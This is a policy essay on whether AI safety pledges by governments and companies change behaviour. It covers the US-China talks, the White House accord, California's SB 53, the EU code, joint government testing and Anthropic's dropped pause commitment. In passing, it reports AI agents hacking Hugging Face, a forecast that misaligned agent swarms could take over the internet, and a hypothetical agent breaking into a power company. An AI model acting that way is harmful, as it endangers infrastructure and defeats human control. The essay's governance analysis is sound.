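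It is unclear whether the US-China dialogue on AI planned for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two countries to use a new dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models. But five days after the leaders met, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session, published an agreed text or confirmed that the dialogue was operating.

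The two governments also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither agreement, only Xi's call for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained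 how the military understanding would work.

Rival governments can make this kind of promise much more precise. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, they specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working about ten weeks later. The AI channel may be harder to design, because the two governments must first agree on what counts as an incident. But they could publish a start date and name the offices responsible without revealing anything sensitive.

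### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it too, but its four main steps are for the companies to take:

1. Set up internal controls on their models.
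2. Give an internal team the job of keeping those controls working and fixing problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor to assess the controls.
4. Have a committee of the board of directors oversee the results.

According to China National Radio's report on the accord (2026), the companies would watch especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and would meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

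*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord left open the possibility that its steps could later become law.

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor and formed a board committee, but they can't easily tell whether its controls are "robust", the word the accord uses, unless the auditor's findings become public. Some of the steps may also change little, as OpenAI's board has already had a safety committee since 2024.

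Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this accord and the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made their promises to a government that favors self-regulation. They did not join the declaration, which mentions standards set by national authorities.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made similar promises to the White House under President Biden. They accepted eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. They gave credit for actions that the companies had publicly disclosed.

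OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as behavior. A company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about how, since a description could help thieves. The low scores show that the public could not verify the promise, but not that most companies left their weights unprotected.

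High scores may overstate the commitments' effect, because a company may get credit for something it was already doing. For example, OpenAI had asked outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before it made the 2023 commitments. The study did not estimate what companies would have done without the commitments.

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because they had a deadline. By March 2025, a month after the French summit, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published safety frameworks. At least one of the 12 was not among the original 16 signatories, so at least five signatories had no framework on METR's list.

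A company could comply with its Seoul pledge by publishing a weak framework. Late in 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score does not necessarily mean a broken promise, because the criteria were the researchers' own and went well beyond what the companies had promised. Companies can also revise their frameworks, including by weakening them.

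This evidence is about firms, and governments may behave quite differently. A developer can test its own model or write its own framework, but a government usually has to fund an agency, pass a law or get companies to cooperate. There appears to be no comparable scoring of the governments that signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and their promises contain little that researchers could score. Risk thresholds are an exception, because ministers in Seoul planned to have proposals ready before a particular summit. That summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

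## Whether AI pledges could change domestic politics and law

Ministers let the Seoul deadline for risk thresholds pass, and no other government penalized them. For AI pledges to achieve more, pressure will probably have to come from inside the countries that make them, as it often did with climate and human rights promises.

### Voters who want rules but vote on prices

Voters can hold a government to a pledge only if they learn that it has fallen short and care enough to change their vote. Most Americans want more AI regulation, including majorities of both parties' voters. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, covered in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026),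 found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favored stricter rules.

It is less clear how much they care. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for September 2026, 1% of Americans named advances in computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, while 17% named the cost of living. Yet when a Fox News poll in May asked directly about AI regulation, nearly eight in ten voters called it extremely or very urgent. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in polling by Blue Rose Research. Gallup's question probably understates concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it may answer "jobs". But of the three polls, Gallup's comes closest to measuring what voters think about unprompted, and a broken AI pledge would have to compete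 with the cost of living for their attention.

Party loyalty may protect politicians less on AI than on climate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opinion is less polarized on AI regulation than on other policies. But voters who want to punish a broken promise also need someone else to vote for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another September survey, in which 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

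Support for rules also seems to hold when polls mention some of the costs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found a majority for stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Neither cost is personal, whereas Tingley and Tomz's climate experiments put a monthly price on each policy. The level of support also depends on the question. *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59% to 78%.

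No published experiment appears to have tested whether an international AI pledge makes people more willing to accept costly rules. In the closest experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented rules. People chose rules that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Respondents in Britain and Germany preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An international label may therefore add little support in the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, although people who dislike international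 rules can still think their government should keep its pledges.

An experiment on trade policy gives another reason for caution. The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin found that people who already had a view on free trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken a trade agreement, while those without one reacted more. Most Americans now have an opinion on AI regulation, so a pledge might not change many minds. But climate pledges changed people's answers even though climate was a familiar partisan issue, and views on AI may not be very firm, since they shift by up to 19 points with the wording of the question. A researcher could test whether an AI pledge changes opinions by telling a random half of a sample about one, then asking everyone whether the government should delay a popular model until it passes a test.

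Britain comes closest to meeting the conditions for voter pressure, because it has competitive elections and its government has signed the Paris Declaration. In the EU, national governments sign the pledges but the European Commission enforces the main AI rules, so voters may not know whom to blame. American voters have no comparable federal pledge to enforce, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

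### What campaigners can see

The human rights record suggests that campaigners need a specific promise, evidence that someone has broken it and enough freedom to act. AI campaigners in the United States and Europe have that freedom, and some are well organized. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The campaigners could make the accusation because anyone could see that Google had released the model without the report.

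Most of what campaigners would like to know is harder to find out. The law exempts three kinds of document from public records requests: reports of critical safety incidents, companies' assessments of the risks of using models internally, and reports from employees (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). From January 2027 the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents, so campaigners may learn that something went wrong without learning which company to criticize. Companies can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

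Employees could fill some of these gaps, but the law protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Amendments removed protection for contractors. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The employee must also have reason to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. An employee who knew only that a government had broken an international AI pledge would not be protected.

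In China, independent groups have little room to campaign against the government, and a developer's employees would take a serious risk by going public.

### From company promises to three sets of rules

Courts helped enforce climate targets where parliaments had turned them into legal duties and someone could sue. Since 2025, lawmakers have turned several promises about AI into duties, but these promises mostly came from companies. The table compares what companies promised in Seoul with SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

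| | Seoul promises, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish one | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Adopt one and carry it out |
| Thresholds | Define when a risk would be intolerable | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | Define which risks are acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | Explain how they are involved, if at all | Describe how the company uses them | Use them, with some exceptions |
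| When to stop | Do not develop or release a model if the risks stay above the thresholds | No rule | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines for breaking the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. Gluck (2026) reports in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that late amendments made the two more alike. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an enforcement office funded by developers.

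The drafting records are better evidence that the Seoul promises influenced these laws than similar wording is, since the same experts and companies might have produced similar rules without a summit. California's legislators were clearly building on what companies did. They wrote into SB 53 that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough. Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act, likewise said that it only puts companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

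The link to an international promise is weaker, because the idea of requiring safety frameworks did not come from the Seoul summit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the bill's inspirations as the EU's AI Act, a report by experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators had introduced SB 1047 three months before the summit, and it also inspired the RAISE Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023.

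The Seoul pledges may still have helped indirectly. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Without that deadline, fewer companies might have had frameworks by the time California's legislators described them as best practice. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that the legislators would otherwise have written a different law.

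International work can influence European rules because Article 56 of the AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it oversees the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cites both these approaches and industry best practice. The EU code also includes the stopping rule that companies promised in Seoul, which California left out. But the draft's opening statement does not credit any particular pledge, and the AI Act would have required a code anyway.

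California's SB 53 offers a similar opening for future pledges because it requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating international standards into their frameworks. If the governments that signed the Paris Declaration publish their planned framework for evaluating models, and it becomes a recognized standard, companies covered by SB 53 would have to address it, even though the United States did not sign the declaration.

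### Easy duties and later challenges

Sceptics can fairly object that these laws mostly require what companies were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already say they follow. Legislators dropped some of the bill's more demanding parts, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

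Even so, the law can protect existing practice. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This protects less than a climate target in statute, because the company chooses the standard and can lower it without legislative approval. Enforcement is also narrower, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, whereas Irish campaigners took their government to court themselves.

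Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies must meet the AI Act's duties whether or not they sign. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, an incentive that most pledges lack, though Meta still refused to sign. While drafters were finishing the code, industry groups complained that it was too restrictive and safety advocates complained that it was too deferential, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

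The American state laws face a more basic threat. In 2025 members of Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress removed the ban before passing the bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. A group that opposes state regulation has also campaigned against Bores in his run for Congress. 商傳媒 reported that, as of early October 2026, Congress had not passed its own AI regulation law.

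Voluntary promises can also become an argument against legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the White House accord as setting a path towards self-regulation. Politicians may find it easier to put off a law if they can point to an agreement that companies have already signed. Bores used company promises to argue for legislation, so the effect of a promise depends partly on who is in power.

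Britain appears to have no statute like SB 53, and its courts do not enforce international promises unless Parliament has made them law. China can impose binding AI rules quickly, but its courts would not make the leadership keep a pledge.

### Whether Chinese officials could carry a safety target

China's carbon targets influenced officials because Beijing could divide them among provinces, measure the results and eventually tie promotions to them. An AI safety target would be much harder to measure because AI risk, unlike carbon dioxide, has no agreed unit. Beijing might end up counting tests or training courses, which could let officials score well on paperwork alone.

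The same officials would also have strong reasons to promote AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, though it has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. In August 2025 the government set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not appear to have published a comparable safety target.

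Zhou and Richardson-Barlow's model of climate policy shows how these goals could conflict. Suppose a city would gain 1 point from strict safety checks if Beijing rewarded them, but lose 4 points of investment if Beijing rewarded only growth. The city adopts the checks only if it thinks the chance that Beijing will reward them is above 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%. If the city stood to lose only 1 point, the threshold would be 50%.

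But Beijing may not need local officials for this. Almost every city has a power station, whereas only a small number of companies build China's most capable models. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment, which focuses strongly on political content, before offering many generative AI services to the public. The central regulator could add tests for other dangers and deal with the companies directly.

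Officials elsewhere depend more on budgets and legal mandates. A pledge could help Britain's AI Security Institute ask the Treasury for more testers, and the EU's AI Office already has legal duties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the American president has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China. Federal officials work for him and would have little reason to treat a safety pledge as an instruction unless he did.

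### An invented testing pledge

Suppose all four governments pledged to test every model above a stated capability before release and publish the results within 60 days. This pledge names an action and a deadline, which few real AI pledges do. But each government would choose its own capability threshold, and a government that set it high enough to cover only models that companies already test would have promised almost nothing. Officials may also need to test a model to find out whether the pledge requires them to test it.

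Suppose ten British models cross the threshold in a year, and the government tests nine and publishes eight results on time. An opposition leader could tell voters that the government kept its promise for only eight of the ten models. But if nobody knew the untested model was above the threshold, the government could report eight out of nine. For the criticism to influence their votes, voters would also need to care about the missing results during an election about prices.

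Activists could check on the sixty-first day after each release whether the company had published its results. They could not do this for models that a company used only internally, because the pledge does not cover them. The deadline could even weaken their case. Google published its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro within 60 days of releasing the model, so if the pledge had been in force, the company could have told the British parliamentarians that it had met the deadline.

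In California, the pledge would be slower than existing law, which already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. It could still add a minimum test that companies did not design themselves. In the EU, the main gain would be publication, because companies must already evaluate the riskiest models but send much of the detail to the AI Office confidentially. Britain would need a new statute before a court could enforce the pledge. The US government would also need a statute, or the next president could drop the pledge.

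China's central regulator could probably organize the tests within its existing approval system. Publishing the results would be harder, because a poor result could embarrass a leading company and the officials who had supported it. If Beijing kept the results secret, foreign governments could not tell whether the tests had taken place, and Chinese officials would have less reason to make the tests demanding.

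## Whether AI pledges could coordinate governments, help them learn and grow stronger

A pledge without penalties can help governments adopt common practices, but it is a poor way to get rivals to restrain themselves. For example, if China tested its models and kept the results secret, other governments might not mind much if they only wanted a common way of testing. They would mind a great deal if they were holding back their own models because they believed China was doing the same.

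### Where governments gain by matching

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A government that used its own definition would mostly hurt itself, because it could not easily compare its incidents with those of other governments, so once several governments have publicly agreed on one, they have little reason to abandon it.

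Governments may still disagree about which definition to adopt. A country with many AI companies will probably want a narrow one that produces fewer embarrassing reports. But if every government would rather accept a definition it doesn't prefer than have no common one, a public pledge that names a definition can settle which one they use.

The United States and China have not agreed on what to call the incidents their planned warning channel will cover. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government promising one for "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The difference may be only one of vocabulary, but officials on both sides will need the same list of which incidents count.

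A warning channel also involves more than matching, because sending a warning can hurt the sender. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington admits it, it loses 2 points from embarrassment. If Washington stays silent and Beijing discovers the break-in, Beijing may take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would lose 10 points. Washington should send the warning if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 2/10, or 20%, so the channel is most useful for incidents that the other side would probably notice anyway.

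A pledge can still help by getting the equipment, staff and vocabulary ready beforehand. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for the US–China incident line, arguing that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes badly wrong.

### Where holding back could cost a lead

Slowing down is different because a company or country that does it alone may fall behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lot of money is also at stake. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

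Governments talk about AI in the same competitive terms. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept controls on chip exports out of the talks when they proposed the incident alerts. The United States then tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance.

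If slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma, even a completely believable pledge won't help. Some people who want a slowdown, however, think a race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. A government that believed this would rather both sides slowed down than win the race, so its situation would be closer to a coordination game. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely such a disaster is, and governments may disagree too. Even a government that wanted both sides to slow down would need good evidence that the other had done so, because slowing down alone might be its worst outcome.

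Some kinds of restraint require governments to give up much less. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments have already renounced those weapons, so they would lose little by promising this, and the promise would probably change little of what they do themselves. It might still lead them to police others more closely.

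### What the government testing network has learned

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments founded the network in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. They dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

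Members ran three joint tests in the network's first year.

| Joint test | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of Meta's openly available models, on general knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Two openly available models, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language, and AI graders were not equally reliable in all of them |
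| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Mostly how to run such tests |

The results are therefore not yet very comparable, and the members have been sensible to work on the methods first. In July 2026 they published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide that covers setting a test's objectives and choosing suitable evaluations. The Paris Declaration's promise to publish findings in a standard format could build on this guide.

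It is unclear how much the United States supports the network. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, does not list the United States among the participants in the third test, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list it among those in the second. But the American testing body, CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, said CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network as well as for rigorous measurement. The Trump administration may find it easier to support an organization that works on measurement than one that works on safety.

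So far the members have compared tests but not policies. In the experimentalist cycle, governments would also report what they did after a worrying result and whether it worked. For example, if Kenya persuaded a developer to fix safeguards that failed in Swahili, Japan could ask how. Without such reports, the network could still produce excellent tests, but governments would not learn from it how to regulate.

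### Whether the evaluators can see enough

Anyone can download the open models used in the first two tests, but evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation to examine the most capable closed models before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more thorough arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. It compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. However, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can later dismiss them, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

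Better access would not solve every problem. Anthropic can examine its own models freely, yet it struggled to tell whether they had become dangerous. By early 2026 the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The Montreal Protocol's committees had an easier task, since a factory could test whether a new solvent cleaned its circuit boards, and the boards did not change every few months.

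### What could serve as a penalty default

Developers will share more if staying silent could leave them worse off. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn its voluntary accord with AI companies into binding regulation. That threat could act as a penalty default, but only if the companies believed it. They had little reason to believe it in September, when Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The threat may become more credible as the balance of power in Washington shifts and calls for restrictions grow. The EU already has a mild penalty default, because companies that reject its code must still prove that they comply with the AI Act.

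It is harder to find an incentive for governments. The United States could offer China more chips in return for shared testing, and fewer if China refused. But the United States restricts chip exports largely to protect its lead, so relaxing the controls would defeat their purpose.

### Whether the norm of human control has changed a decision

Many governments now say that people must stay in control of AI. Xi said so at the September summit in Washington, and the leaders' Call for Control states that aim in its title. Yet there appears to be no public case of a government giving up or delaying a useful AI system because nobody could reliably control it.

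The most specific promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American policy had required this since 2022, so the United States did not have to change its policy. The promise could still make a later reversal more awkward.

The norm has spread easily partly because it is vague. "Human control" can mean that a person approves each action, that someone can switch the system off, or that the state supervises the companies. China's political tests for chatbots would satisfy the last meaning. Leaders of only 20 countries signed the Call for Control at its launch, far short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, which would be roughly 65. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that some countries matter more because a norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For AI, those are the United States and China,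 and neither signed.

Companies offer slightly better evidence. In September 2026, Altman scaled back OpenAI's development, and Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down as a precaution. Both have said publicly that developers must be able to control their models. But they made these decisions soon after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and fear of another incident would explain the decisions even if no norm had influenced them.

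### Slow agreements and fast models

Even successful environmental agreements took years to strengthen. Eleven years passed between the Vienna Convention and the end of most CFC use in industrialized countries, and fifteen between the first acid rain convention and the Oslo protocol. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost the whole history of AI as a mass product would fit within one five-year round of Paris pledges.

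Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. His forecast may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, an agreement that needs a decade to become useful would come too late. Governments have started meeting more often, with only six months between the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, but this has not yet made their pledges steadily stronger. Far fewer governments signed the Paris Declaration than had signed at Bletchley, and its promises have no deadlines, unlike the plan for risk thresholds in Seoul.

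Clean energy became easier to promise as it got cheaper, and the same has happened with some AI safety measures. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It reported that the version it tested in early 2025 raised the cost of running a model by about 24%, while a version it described in January 2026 raised it by about 1%. Some other companies have adopted similar filters. Hale's theory of catalytic cooperation would predict roughly this pattern.

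The comparison with solar power has limits. A solar panel that works today will still be adequate in ten years, but safeguards must keep up with more capable models and attackers. RAND, a research organization, considers its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the world's best state hackers, impossible to meet at present. People also have a reason to buy solar power once it is cheap, whereas running a model without a filter will still be cheaper than running it with one. And a six-week delay may set a company back further as the whole field speeds up.

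### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

A company can also weaken its own pledge. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It now promises to maintain its existing protections and lists the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

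Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

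Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. Since the policy's second version, in 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

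Williams and Freund still criticize the change on several grounds. An actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and calling the risk unacceptable in a report that defends a release will not have the same effect. Other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic has added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but it mostly sets the goals and judges its progress itself. On balance, Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than make a promise it would not keep.

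Nine months later, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The company held back even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause, which suggests that its caution did not depend on the promise. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks was a delay it could tolerate. The old commitment was supposed to matter when Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier by pausing.

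Canada did something similar when it left the Kyoto Protocol. In both cases, the commitment failed before the most expensive part came due. A government that promised to restrain its AI industry would face the same pressure, and it would know less about a foreign rival's models than Anthropic knows about OpenAI's.

### Whether to start with voluntary or binding agreements

One argument for starting with voluntary commitments is that much is still unknown. A treaty written in 2023 might have required tests that are now useless, and amending it could have taken years. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its policy three more times in the three months after February, according to its version history. Voluntary practices can also spread. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then began to require them. *We Must Pace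 the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a race to the top and explains one way it works. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice.

Advocates of binding, verified agreements can reply that voluntary promises fail when keeping them requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic has explained why. Good behavior by most developers is also not enough if a single one can cause a global catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers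 in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check on the others.

Compliance would be difficult to check because inspectors can find a large data center by its electricity use, but can't easily tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Binding treaties are also slow. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took more than seven years to enter into force. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubts that Anthropic really wants one.

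Voluntary pledges have the better case for incident reports, test methods and other problems where governments mainly need to match one another or find out what works. The case for binding agreements is stronger when restraint could make a country lose its lead, though these agreements look unlikely now. Governments could start developing ways to verify a slowdown without having agreed to one, because they may have no way to check it if they wait until they want one.

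### How the mechanisms compare

The ranking below is a judgment about how likely each mechanism is to make AI pledges change what governments do in the next few years. Law ranks above learning because legislators have already turned some companies' promises into legal duties, while the testing network has not yet shown that it has changed any government's policy. Voters rank low despite strong public support for regulation, because few people seem likely to base their vote on a broken AI pledge.

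| Rank | Mechanism | Plausibility for AI | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching on incident definitions, test formats and warning channels | High | An agreed definition of an incident and named offices that use it |
| 2 | National laws and courts | Fairly high | Government pledges specific enough to write into law, and outsiders with the right to sue |
| 3 | Learning from joint tests | Moderate | Secure access to the most capable models, and results that arrive before the next model |
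| 4 | Officials who treat a pledge as an instruction | Moderate | A measure of safety that affects budgets and promotions |
| 5 | Activists | Moderate | Public evidence of broken promises, especially about models that companies use internally |
| 6 | Ratcheting | Fairly low | Fixed dates for revision, and safeguards that improve as fast as the models |
| 7 | Voters | Low | Voters who hear about a broken pledge and care about it as much as prices |
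| 8 | The norm of human control | Low | A meaning precise enough to rule something out, and support from the United States and China in practice |
| 9 | Shared expectations of restraint | Very low | Reliable proof that rivals have slowed down too |
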